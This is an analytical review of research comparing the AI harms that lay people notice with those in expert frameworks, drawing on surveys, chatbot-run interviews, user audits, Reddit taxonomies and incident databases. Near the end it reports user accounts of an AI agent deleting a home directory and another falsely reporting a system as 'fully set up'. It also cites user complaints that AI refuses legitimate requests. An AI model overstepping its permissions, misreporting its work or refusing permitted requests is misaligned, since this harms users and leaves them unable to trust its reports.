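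| Expert concern | Did the crowd raise it? | Matching topic, or reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided evidence, such as biased data | Yes | "Bias" |
| Inconclusive evidence | Loosely | "Harmful results" |
| Unfair outcomes | Loosely | "Harmful results" |
| Inscrutable evidence: people cannot tell how the algorithm reaches its results | No | Workers saw only a brief description |
| Transformative effects: changes to society itself | No | Workers mostly thought on a smaller scale |
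| Traceability: who is responsible for a harm | No | Nobody asked them |

The crowd is only partly responsible for its low score of three out of six. Workers could hardly judge from a short summary whether an algorithm was inscrutable, and they had no particular reason to discuss who should answer for a harm. Barnett and Diakopoulos think a different question or a more technical group might have produced answers about transformative effects. Privacy, which came up in a quarter of the explanations, arguably already belongs under transformative effects.

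The successes are equally uncertain, because "harmful results" is broad enough to match almost any expert concern. The researchers also asked only how much of the expert list the crowd had covered, not which of the crowd's answers the list lacked. The worry about neglected fire risks would have been a good one to check.

### Asking what happens if nobody builds it

Most impact assessments ask what a system will do. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, also asked what would happen without it. They surveyed 295 people in the United States, whom they had recruited in equal groups by ethnicity and age, and the survey took about 25 minutes. It had four steps:

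1. Participants read about a system much like today's chatbots and image generators, and then about a far more capable one five to ten years away. They listed tasks that each could take over and chose the task it would change most.
2. They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harms if people misused it, and the harms if it worked badly.
3. They imagined that nobody ever built this application, and described the harms and benefits of doing without it.
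4. They decided whether somebody should build it.

Participants therefore came up with both the applications and the impacts, although the survey had already divided harms into misuse and failure. The researchers read roughly a quarter of the answers and then wrote categories, which the language model GPT-4 applied to the rest. The table gives the share of participants who mentioned each of the six main themes.

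| Harm of building the application | If people misuse it | If it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological effects | 35.3% | 26.4% |
| Economic impact | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Safety and security risks | 21.7% | 7.8% |
| Physical effects | 16.9% | 29.8% |
| Poor quality and reliability | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Less human learning and development | 12.9% | 12.5% |

The same people gave different answers when asked about misuse and about failure. Manipulation fell from 12.9 percent under misuse to 1 percent under failure, while physical injury rose from 12.9 to 23.7 percent. The drop in manipulation is reasonable, since a manipulator wants the system to work. An assessor who asks only about malfunctions will therefore hear almost nothing about manipulation, however many people take part.

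Mun and colleagues compared the harms participants named with the framework by Solaiman and colleagues, and report that participants added some harms or described them in more detail, such as distrust of AI, distrust of institutions, and stalled progress. Roughly one participant in twenty mentioned each kind of distrust. One feared that a faulty medical system would reduce trust in medical professionals, which could harm people who never used the system. Solaiman and colleagues already had a category for trustworthiness, including trust in media and information, so these answers are stronger evidence that the framework described distrust too broadly than that it left distrust out.

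Stalled progress included delays to science and to the fight against climate change. Only 2 percent of participants, or about six people, mentioned it under misuse, but they rated its scale at 7.5 on average, the highest of any theme. Economic harm came up sixteen times as often and scored 5.4. Each person rated only the harm they had described, so these scores don't show that the public would rank stalled progress first. Still, they are another reason to keep rare answers.

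Participants seldom mentioned two of the experts' concerns, the environmental harm from AI and the working conditions of people who label its data. Both are hard to notice while using a chatbot. When asked about not building the application, two participants (0.7 percent) named an environmental benefit, one of them citing AI's high energy use.

People were much more likely to mention what they might lose when answering that question. When describing harms, 2.4 percent of participants mentioned social isolation in the misuse question and 4.4 percent in the failure question. When describing the benefits of not building the application, 13.2 percent said that people would have more contact with one another or rely on one another more. Up to 9.5 percent listed overreliance as a harm, but 26.4 percent listed less dependence on technology as a benefit of not building. The categories are not exact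 opposites, but the differences are large. In the discovery model, a 90 percent chance of hearing about human contact at least once would take 95 people with the misuse question, more than five times the 17 needed with the question about not building.

It also allowed participants to propose alternatives. One person who opposed an AI for grocery shopping thought that, without it, people would have to go out and meet others. This remark has no obvious place in a list of a system's harms, and neither does the view of the Lombardijen residents who cared more about rubbish than about cameras.

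### What goes with support for building

In the final step, 83 percent of participants said somebody should build the application they had chosen. Mun and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how strongly each rating was associated with that decision, holding the other ratings constant. The strongest predictor of support was the perceived harm of not building, with a coefficient of 0.27. The perceived benefit of not building came next, at −0.20, so people who saw more benefit in not building were less supportive. The benefits of building had a coefficient of 0.16. The two kinds of harm from building had coefficients of −0.08 and −0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

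If that result is right, a conventional list of harms leaves out the considerations that best track people's decisions. Two people might expect the same harms from an AI medical adviser but disagree about whether to build it because one has a good doctor and the other has none.

The result does not show that thinking about the alternative changed anyone's mind. Participants answered the questions about it just before deciding, so their answers were fresh in their minds. Their general attitudes to AI may also have influenced both their answers and their decisions. Someone who dislikes AI might rate the harm of doing without it as low for that reason alone. Among the people who opposed their chosen application, 55 percent thought that even the present-day technology should not exist, compared with 14 percent of all participants. When Mun and colleagues accounted for participants' confidence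 in their decisions, the harms of building did have a measurable effect, but it was less than half as large as the effect of the harms of not building.

### Objections that do not depend on consequences

The same research group next studied how people justify their decisions. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) gave each of 197 people descriptions of five AI applications. About half the participants considered systems that do a human job, such as lawyer or telemarketer, and the rest considered health applications, such as a nutrition planner. For each application, participants completed a sentence saying it should or should not be developed "because...", and then described what would change their minds.

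The average scores imply that 93 percent wanted someone to develop the AI nutrition planner and 83 percent the AI IT support specialist, but only 52 percent the AI lawyer and 38 percent the AI primary school teacher. Support for the health applications fell as their risk level under the EU's AI Act rose, so the public's ranking of those applications roughly agreed with the experts'.

Mun and colleagues then divided the reasons into two types. A cost-benefit reason concerns results, such as saving time or giving more people access to medical advice. A rule-based reason is a judgment that the use itself is right or wrong. One participant wrote of the telemarketer, "Having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral". Over 90 percent of the reasons given for the IT specialist and the nutrition planner were cost-benefit reasons. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher,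 at 30 percent, and the lawyer, at 22 percent. People who gave rule-based reasons were more likely to oppose an application, even after the researchers controlled for the other features of their answers.

This is a problem for any kind of impact assessment. If a parent says a machine should not teach small children, an assessor can look for a consequence behind the objection, perhaps that children learn worse without human contact. Some participants did argue this, but others would presumably still object if the children learned just as well. Recording their answer as "worse education" would misrepresent it, and an assessor who records only consequences would have to leave it out. Open questions are good at revealing such objections, but they don't settle how much weight the objections should have.

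Participants' conditions for changing their minds are easier to use. One participant would accept an AI that interviewed applicants for government benefits if it only read and screened their applications and made no decisions. Another would turn against the AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. People most often mentioned effects on society for the jobs (45 percent of answers) and how well the system worked for the health applications (53 percent). Developers could use such answers to decide what to change, which few taxonomies of harm let them do.

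The study also found that people who used generative AI more often were more willing to accept the applications, while those who knew more about AI ethics were less willing. Men were more accepting than other participants. The choice of whom to ask can therefore affect the results. For example, a survey of an AI company's customers will probably find more goodwill towards AI than a survey of the public.

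### When a machine asks the follow-up questions

Human interviewers can follow up on vague answers, which written questions don't allow, but using them to interview thousands of people is too expensive. Several groups have therefore used language models as interviewers.

The clearest test of what open questions add concerns migration rather than AI. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had a language model interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy. The same people then answered every migration question from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a standard academic survey. The interviews revealed considerations that the questionnaire did not cover, and groups with similar questionnaire scores thought about migration in markedly different ways. To illustrate, Wuttke and colleagues imagine three people who oppose immigration equally strongly.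 One cannot find a flat, another distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration, and the third repeats their family's opinion.

Because the same people answered both, differences between samples cannot explain the result. But attitude surveys are designed to measure how strongly people hold a view, not to list every reason for it. A framework written to list AI impacts might do better. The interviewer also matters. When Wuttke and colleagues tried a newer model, GPT-5, it went off topic and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they kept the older GPT-4o.

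Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran the largest interview study about AI. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude first asked what people hoped AI would do for them, then whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to what they valued. Claude also sorted the answers.

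People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and 11 percent raised none. The most common were unreliability (27 percent), jobs and the economy (22 percent), and loss of human autonomy (22 percent). Almost 12 percent worried that AI was too restricted and refused legitimate requests, and 18 percent said that AI took up time they had expected to save, because they had to check its work or because their employers and clients now expected more. Neither of these last two concerns is among Weidinger and colleagues' 21 risks, and the MIT repository's 24 subdomains don't include excessive restriction. Weidinger and colleagues' list includes false information, but not the hours people spend checking for it. They wrote it before most people had used these AI systems, so the missing concerns may have become apparent only with use.

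Anthropic also separated what people had experienced or observed from what they merely expected:

| Harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI leads to worse decisions | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Time savings prove illusory | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Economic displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Weaker thinking skills | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |

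This distinction is useful because assessors have to verify the two kinds of answer differently. They can measure the hours somebody has lost to checking, but they need a forecast to judge whether somebody who expects to lose a job is right, and that expectation may have come from the news. Answers also varied by occupation. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to have seen thinking skills decline, presumably in their students. This would make sense if people know most about the harms they encounter at work, though a teacher cannot easily tell how much of the decline AI caused.

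Experts' usual concerns also came up, but not often. About 5 percent of people mentioned bias, 4 percent (about 3,200 people) mentioned environmental costs, and 3 percent mentioned harm to children and other vulnerable groups. In a sample this large, an impact that only one person in 10,000 would think of should come up about eight times. Those eight answers would not be visible in a table of percentages, where the rarest concern Anthropic reports, geopolitics, came from roughly 1,600 people. Anthropic published a browsable collection of quotations but did not compare the answers with an expert framework. Its analysis therefore mainly shows how common familiar impacts are, even though the sample was large enough to discover rare ones.

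All the participants were active Claude users talking to Claude, and they had just described their hopes. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made their answers more positive. People who had given up on AI, or who knew it only as the system that rejected their application, had little chance of taking part.

### Recalling a worry and recognising one

A conventional survey that Anthropic ran at about the same time shows how much a list of options changes the answers. In that survey, 51,993 Americans, weighted to represent the population aged 16 and over, rated their concern about each of 20 possible harms (Anthropic, 2026). Sixty-four percent were worried about job loss and 56 percent about people becoming unable to think for themselves. In the open interviews, only about 25 percent of North Americans raised jobs or the economy.

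The gap may be partly because the interviewees were Claude users, who are not typical Americans. But among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54 percent were worried about job loss, more than twice the share in the interviews. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to the format. People recognise a worry on a list more easily than they think of it unprompted, and the survey counted people who were only "somewhat worried".

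An open question measures what comes to mind first, so an impact that few people mention may still matter to many. Assessors who want to discover impacts should ask the open question before showing a list. If they want to know how many people share a concern, they need to show the list afterwards.

### Small harms at work

In another set of interviews, Anthropic (2025) had Claude ask 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 people in creative work and 125 scientists about a narrower subject, using AI in their jobs. In the general group, 69 percent mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker kept quiet about using it because a colleague hated AI. A salesperson said colleagues felt slighted when they received AI-written emails.

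The stigma affects whether people admit to using AI, and so whether a manager knows which work needs checking. It is not a catastrophe, and an outside expert might easily overlook it. The percentage is less reliable than the examples because Anthropic's researchers gave the interviewer a research goal and their hypotheses about each group before the interviews. Some people may have mentioned stigma because a question led them to it.

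The interviews also show the limits of what people know about themselves. Sixty-five percent said AI mainly helped them with tasks at work, and 35 percent said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's earlier analysis of actual conversations with Claude found a nearly even split, with 47 percent helping and 49 percent doing. The two samples differed, and people may rework an answer after the conversation ends, so the logs are not necessarily right. But an assessor who wants to know how much work people hand over to AI should not rely on people's own descriptions alone. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions.

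### Interviews checked against expert reports

*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing whether the public knows something that experts have missed, which Anthropic did not set out to do. A chatbot interviewed 1,058 US adults from varied backgrounds about AI's effects on the economy. The researchers also collected 122,191 quotations on the subject from about 5.5 million Reddit posts. They used a language model to sort the interview responses and the quotations into themes, which they compared with the themes of authoritative policy reports.

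The public's comments covered many of the themes the reports emphasised, but also raised emerging concerns and ones specific to certain communities. The overlap suggests that ordinary people can reconstruct much of what the experts wrote about the economy, though some may have learned it from news about the same reports. The emerging concerns would be more valuable, because people can describe a change in their work on the day it happens, while a report takes months to write. To establish that the public had noticed these issues early, and didn't simply have different concerns from the experts, someone would need to check whether later reports took them up.

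Liu and colleagues had earlier asked 11 policy researchers to try a prototype that analysed Reddit posts. Some distrusted the material because Reddit's users are not representative and its discussions cluster around particular communities. As with the open questionnaire in "GM Nation?", these biases matter more for counting opinions than for discovering impacts, where a cluster of freelance translators, for instance, might be especially useful.

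## Harms that users report in AI systems already in use

In the scenario and open-question studies, people mostly imagined what AI might do. Once a system is in use, people can describe how it has affected them, often before any researcher asks. These reports come only after somebody has been harmed, but others can check whether they are right, which is not yet possible for a story set in 2028.

### How Twitter users tested a photo cropper

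An algorithm audit means querying a system repeatedly and drawing conclusions from its output, according to a definition quoted in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). Specialists usually design such audits, but *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed and investigated a fault during ordinary use of a system.

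In September 2020, a Twitter user noticed during a video call that Zoom failed to recognise a Black colleague's face, and he posted a wide screenshot of the two of them. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only the lighter-skinned man. When the user swapped the two halves of the picture, the preview still left out his colleague.

Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. His red tie might have been the reason, so somebody swapped it with Obama's blue one, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others then varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

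Twitter had tested the cropper for bias before introducing it. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, the company said it had compared each pair of demographic groups 200 times without finding racial or gender bias, but conceded that it should have anticipated the potential for harm. The users' evidence was also inconclusive, since people tend to share striking results. One user ran a more careful experiment of 92 trials with faces on a plain white background, and the cropper favoured the Black faces.

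*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) settled much of this from inside the company. The cropper used a model that scored each point of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, then centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. The researchers joined photographs of celebrities from two groups side by side, 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The model strongly favoured women over men, and favoured white people over Black people less strongly. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, it chose the woman 63.5 percent of the time.

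When the model scored each photograph separately, the preference for white faces shrank among women and reversed among men. The researchers suspected that lighter skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds in most photographs. That would also explain the result on white backgrounds.

The users were therefore right that the cropper could favour white people, though the effect was weaker than the most popular examples suggested. Yee and colleagues did not confirm a second complaint, that it focused on women's bodies instead of their heads. In a small sample of celebrity photographs, 100 of each sex, it missed the head at most three times for either sex, usually because of a badge or number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* tests for the same fault in full-length photographs taken in front of logo-covered backdrops, where lettering seems more likely to draw the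 crop away from a face.

Yee and colleagues recommended removing the automatic crop, partly because users had no say in how their pictures appeared, a problem that no measure of bias would have revealed. In March 2021, Twitter announced that it would let people post full photos (Saint-Vil, *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women*, 2021). The company said that users' feedback had prompted the new analysis (Twitter, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, 2021).

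This is better evidence of lay people changing a system than any of the workshops provide. But racial bias was already on Twitter's list, and the company's test had failed to detect it, so this isn't an example of a framework omitting an impact. Shen and colleagues mention in passing a case that comes closer to an omission. A team spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, and learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

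### Why some complaints spread

In January 2019, more than a year before the McConnell experiments, another user pointed out that Twitter's preview of a news story cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. Hardly anybody joined in, although the people who started the two investigations had similar numbers of followers. Shen and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020.

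The size of a protest is also a poor guide to whether the complaint is correct. Many small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They discussed this on Yelp's own forums, and nearly 700 lawsuits followed, all unsuccessful. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel given the lowest mark for everything still scored 2.5 out of 10. They were right, as anyone could check by filling in the review form, but the site gave them no way to talk to each other and the case got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

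The word "everyday" may also mislead readers about who finds these faults. Nine of the 15 cases began with someone Shen and colleagues describe as a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. Latanya Sweeney, for example, was a professor of government and technology when a search for her own name produced an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. Her training helped her investigate the problem, but she found it because it had happened to her. Specialists who are also affected may be unusually good at finding such faults, which makes it hard to credit the discoveries to the public in general.

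Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more. So these cases, like the farmers' disputes, show that users can find real faults, but they don't show how often users' suspicions are correct.

### Asking community auditors about government systems

*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) asked 110 people, recruited online, to act as auditors of government AI systems. Each person judged up to three of 13 scenarios, such as an algorithm that decides which applicants get public housing first. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be and chose, from a list, the groups that the system might harm, and the study kept their wrong answers.

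In 81.5 percent of responses, people chose at least one group that the researchers had expected, but on average they chose only 51.6 percent of the expected groups. They recognised race and national origin more than 86 percent of the time when these were relevant, but gender only half the time, age 43 percent and being a parent 29 percent. These results are modest given that participants had just watched a video on AI bias and read a worked example in which a fictional social worker audited a hiring system.

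People's risk ratings rose with the severity that the researchers had assigned, but by only 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale, so the most severe scenario would score about half a point more than the least severe. People did distinguish between the systems, but their agreement with the experts was fairly weak.

Participants also named groups that the researchers had not expected in any scenario, including veterans and people of a particular marital status. Jackson and colleagues count these answers as false positives but acknowledge that they may reflect a broader social awareness. If a housing algorithm would in fact disadvantage veterans, the researchers missed an affected group. Scoring answers against an expert list can measure what lay people overlook, but it counts anything they add as an error.

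Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the participants had no personal stake in the systems. In that respect they were more like jurors than like the man whose colleague had vanished from a preview. The most open question was what each system might be failing to consider, but the published analysis concentrates on the ratings and the groups.

### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

Most people who have trouble with an AI system never start a campaign about it. Some do complain on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. A team at Google, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to turn such complaints into a taxonomy. (Jacqueline Rowe, the first author, is not the Rowe who evaluated "GM Nation?".) The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026, and the work had five stages:

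1. The researchers wrote instructions for recognising a post about AI harm and refined them on posts they had labelled by hand. They had the model apply the instructions to a sample from all active forums, then kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of such posts.
2. The model read 5.7 million posts from these forums and kept about 575,000, or one in ten.
3. For each remaining post, it recorded who was harmed, who was using the AI, why the author was writing, how serious the author thought the harm was, and which kinds of data and AI capability were involved. It then summarised the harm in two or three sentences.
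4. It extracted 1.6 million short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until 43,000 were left. The researchers gave it the 20,000 that occurred in the most posts and told it to arrange them in two levels. The result was 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
5. The model returned to the full posts and assigned each one to every category that clearly fitted.

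The process cost about $3,500 in computing, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat it every month. The researchers checked samples from each stage by hand and accepted some noise. In one check, 30 percent of the posts the model had kept did not concern AI harm.

The model built its taxonomy without being given an expert one, which makes this one of the most bottom-up designs in the field. Expert thinking still had some influence, because the third-stage questions drew partly on the categories of existing incident databases and the model was presumably trained on a lot of writing about AI ethics.

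The cut in the fourth stage matters more for discovery because it removed the rarest concepts, which made up over half of the merged set. Someone looking for unfamiliar harms would do better to read the 23,000 discarded concepts.

The largest category is "user frustration and dissatisfaction", which applies to 45 percent of the posts. It includes slow responses, usage limits and other annoyances that the researchers consider a low priority for policy. Errors and fabrications come next at 16 percent, followed by psychological distress at 14 percent.

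### How much of the expert list the posts recovered

Two of the researchers compared the new taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They judged that the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3. Grouping their judgments by domain shows where the gaps are:

| Domain in the MIT repository | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
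|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Rowe and colleagues write that their taxonomy "reliably covers established expert-defined risks". That claim is true of the first three domains, where the taxonomy covers all seven entries, but in the last two it fully covers 3 of 12. Overall, it covers 54 percent of entries if only full matches count, and 88 percent if partial matches also count.

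Some of the partial matches are generous. The researchers matched the repository's entry on competitive dynamics, which is about pressure on AI developers to race one another, to complaints about exaggerated marketing. They matched AI that pursues its own goals to chatbots that ignore instructions and agents that run out of control. Either of these last two problems may be a small version of what experts fear, but an assessor who knew only the complaint would be unlikely to infer the larger risk.

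The three missing entries are the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. A few posts mentioned such subjects, but too few for the model to give them a subcategory. The environment came up rarely or not at all in the news stories, Mun and colleagues' survey, Anthropic's interviews and the Reddit taxonomy. These four studies used different methods, so any one method is unlikely to explain the gap. An expert list is a better source for people who want an assessment to include electricity and water use.

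### Whether the additions were new

Rowe and colleagues also name four harms that they say the MIT taxonomy lacks, but in their own comparison they match three of them, at least loosely, to entries in the taxonomy.

| Harm that users described | Posts in the subcategory | Nearest MIT entry in the researchers' comparison | Most plausible kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief when a companion chatbot is withdrawn or changed | 8,477 | None | Omitted |
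| Unfair or unpredictable pay algorithms in gig work | 34,023 | Unequal performance across groups; decline in employment quality | Named too broadly |
| Training AI on people's data without their consent | 8,091 | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Named too broadly |
| Extra work from adopting AI too early | 12,017, including other complaints about hype | Competitive dynamics (partial match) | Omitted, or added too late |

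Of the harms users report, grief is the one that expert frameworks are most likely to have missed. Posts about it jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. They rose less sharply when Character.AI, a companion service, restricted access for under-18s and phased out older models. One user thanked a model that had been a companion for six months and wrote, "My grief lives in a little corner of my heart". Another did not want an AI friend but missed the old model's tone and thought users should be able to choose it.

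These posts show that the invented student's fear of losing her chatbot friend overnight was realistic. They also suggest remedies that a general warning about emotional dependence would not, such as advance notice, gradual withdrawal and a way to save old conversations.

None of the expert taxonomies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed included this harm, but they cite earlier work by De Freitas and Cohen, who had warned that changes to companion services could distress users. The taxonomies' developers could have found the harm by searching the research literature more often, without using Reddit posts.

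The complaints about gig work are a good reason to use more specific categories. One delivery driver accepted an order at 2.45 pm, was told to collect it by 2.43 pm, and was then marked down by the system for lateness. An assessor who compared pay between men and women, or between ethnic groups, might find nothing wrong with a system that treats everyone this badly. About six times as many posts concerned gig-work algorithms as discrimination between demographic groups. That ratio fits Metcalf and colleagues' warning that fairness research concentrates on the groups that employment law protects, but the posts came largely from forums for delivery drivers and data labellers.

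Consent fits poorly under its assigned heading in the MIT list, which concerns the devaluation of human effort. One user was dismayed that an email provider had switched on AI training by default, and another kept a written record of privacy settings because updates kept reversing them. Neither was complaining about devalued effort. An assessor using the list could easily consider artists' lost income under that heading without checking a product's privacy settings.

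The posts about work describe managers who order staff to use AI without knowing what it can do, leaving employees to correct its output. These posts made up a steadily growing share of the data over the 18 months. Anthropic's interviews include a similar complaint, that promised time savings had turned into time spent checking. Two separate sources therefore point to a harm that became obvious only after employers adopted the tools.

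This evidence does not show that experts rank any of the four harms too low. A count of posts measures how often people write about a harm, which depends on how many people are affected and how much they like to post. It does not measure severity, so eight thousand people in mourning could produce the same count as eight thousand people annoyed by a settings page.

Rowe and colleagues compared their 47 subcategories with 24 headings and their descriptions, so the longer list was almost bound to look more detailed. The repository also lists individual risks under those headings, and some may describe these harms exactly. Searching those entries would test much better whether the additions are new. Even at the level of headings, only seven of the 47 subcategories have no match in the researchers' comparison, either directly or through their parent category. Four of the seven are kinds of user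 frustration, and the others are grief, anxiety about AI, and harassment by automated lenders and debt collectors.

### Why most posts are about the writer

In more than 70 percent of the posts, the person harmed was the author. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the individualistic nature of Reddit discussions. People also find it hard to connect a large social change with a particular product. A driver can see that an app has cut her pay this week, but not that a few companies are gaining control over the labour market.

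The researchers' rules probably raised the figure. They told the model to keep a hypothetical harm only if the post clearly expressed anxiety, dread or other distress. They excluded posts that named no AI tool and generic complaints about corporate policies. Each of these rules could exclude a calm argument that AI companies are becoming too powerful, while a frightened post about the writer's own chat history would be kept. The researchers also left out comments, where some of the debate about society may take place.

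The rules were sensible for collecting experiences of harm, but they weaken any conclusion about what the public fails to see. The filter may have discarded many posts about concentration of power before the taxonomy was built. Researchers could test this by rerunning the pipeline with a filter that accepts predictions and political arguments, and checking whether the three missing entries appear.

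First-person reports miss some harms. A job applicant who never learns that a program rejected her cannot report it. People may not notice that a recommendation system has slowly changed what they read. Someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to commit suicide may not live to report it, so reporting of the worst cases depends on relatives, doctors or journalists. Collecting more first-person reports would not fill these gaps.

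The same narrowness is useful when only the user can see the harm. Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's computer or accounts, rose steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another user's agent repeatedly reported that a system was "fully set up" when it had never built the part that made the system work. Experts had long discussed AI that acts against its users' wishes. These users added the practical problem that they could not tell from the agent's own report what it had done.

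### Comparing foresight with recorded incidents

Incident databases offer another way to check what experts foresaw. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm and groups those about the same event. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 incidents from this database with risks predicted by researchers and by developers. The researchers' predictions came from an earlier version of the MIT repository, which listed 967 risks. The developers' predictions came from model cards, which are documents that accompany models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and may include a section on risks.

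| Type of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | Under 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and toxic content made up another 44 percent of the risks developers wrote about and 27 percent of the incidents. Technical failures made up 37 percent of the risks and 24 percent of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 percent of the incidents, yet developers seem to write much less about what a fraudster might do with a model than about what they can test in it.

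Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is much stronger for developers. For researchers, the gap in malicious use is only five percentage points. A list of risks also shouldn't be expected to have the same proportions as the news, because a single entry on deepfake scams can cover a hundred of them.

Model cards are an incomplete record even of the risks that developers know about. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85 percent had nothing of substance in that section, mostly because the developer had left the standard template blank. A developer who left it blank may still have known that criminals could misuse the model.

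The comparison can show that experts gave a type of harm too little attention, but not that they omitted one, because Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the incidents into the MIT repository's seven domains. An incident that fit none of the domains would have been placed in one anyway or left unclassified. Grouping the incidents first, without a framework, would allow a new category to appear.

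The incident database's reliance on news coverage causes a further problem. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18 percent of the risks researchers identified but only 4 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues think the researchers were looking ahead, since such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. That is plausible, because pay in a profession can fall gradually without any single event to report. But if a match with the database counts as a success and a mismatch as a sign of foresight, the comparison can't show that the researchers were wrong. Wage statistics and electricity meter readings would test these predictions better than a count of news stories.

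Rowe and colleagues argue that social media can reveal harms faster than incident databases or new editions of expert lists. The grief over GPT-4o was visible in their data within days, but they ran the analysis in August 2026, when they could already look up the dates of the product changes. OpenAI had also noticed the complaints without this method, since it briefly brought GPT-4o back in response to the backlash. To show that the pipeline gives early warning, researchers would have to run it as posts appear, publish each alert with its date, and count both the false alarms and the harms it identified before a journalist or an expert did.

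## Surveys that compare the public with experts

Everyone in a survey rates the same items, so researchers can measure how much each harm worries people, which they cannot do by counting posts. Fixed answers also let them compare the public's priorities with experts' and find out which uses of AI most people have never heard of. But respondents cannot report an impact that is missing from the form. These surveys can therefore help test whether a framework ranks an impact too low, but they are almost useless for testing whether it omits one.

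Some surveys also include open questions, and one of these provides the best evidence on which faults in AI people fail to notice.

### Failures people name and failures they recognise

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States. They took 12 types of failure from an expert list based on reported incidents and wrote 24 scenarios to illustrate them. In most scenarios, the participant uses an invented chatbot called Waso, for example to plan a weekend.

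Each participant saw one scenario in one of two randomly assigned formats. Some read only what they were using the chatbot for, then wrote what might go wrong and the possible consequences. Others also read what had gone wrong and wrote only about the consequences. The researchers coded the answers.

Eight people trained in responsible AI, seven students and one assistant professor, checked the scenarios. Four of them judged each scenario, and in 21 of the 24 cases at least three agreed that it illustrated the intended failure. They did not take the survey, so the study compares the public with an expert list, not with experts' own answers.

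The table shows how often participants mentioned some types of failure, first when explaining their opinion of what AI can do and then when saying what might go wrong in a scenario.

| Type of failure | Explaining their opinion of AI | Saying what might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unsatisfactory output | 10.5% | 27.8% |
| Invented facts | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| Malicious use | Rare | Rare |
| Problems in collecting or using data | Rare | Rare |
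| Developers not making a system's limits clear | Rare | Rare |
| Uses the developers did not anticipate | Rare | Rare |

Participants mostly named faults that a user can see on the screen. Li and colleagues attribute this to their experience with generative AI, which 93 percent had used. The few who had not used it were more likely to bring up data collection, and one of them said AI was built on "the theft of intellectual properties".

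The task probably explains some of the gaps. Someone imagining a weekend away has little reason to think about how a company gathered its training data. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that casting participants as the user may have kept them from thinking of malicious users.

The two formats help show whether people fail to understand a problem or only fail to think of it. About 20 people saw each version of each scenario. The next table gives the consequence people mentioned most often in each of five scenarios, and how many people mentioned it.

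| Task | What went wrong | Named without being told what went wrong | Named after being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting legal advice about property lines | The chatbot cites a law that does not exist | Legal trouble (14) | Legal trouble (17) |
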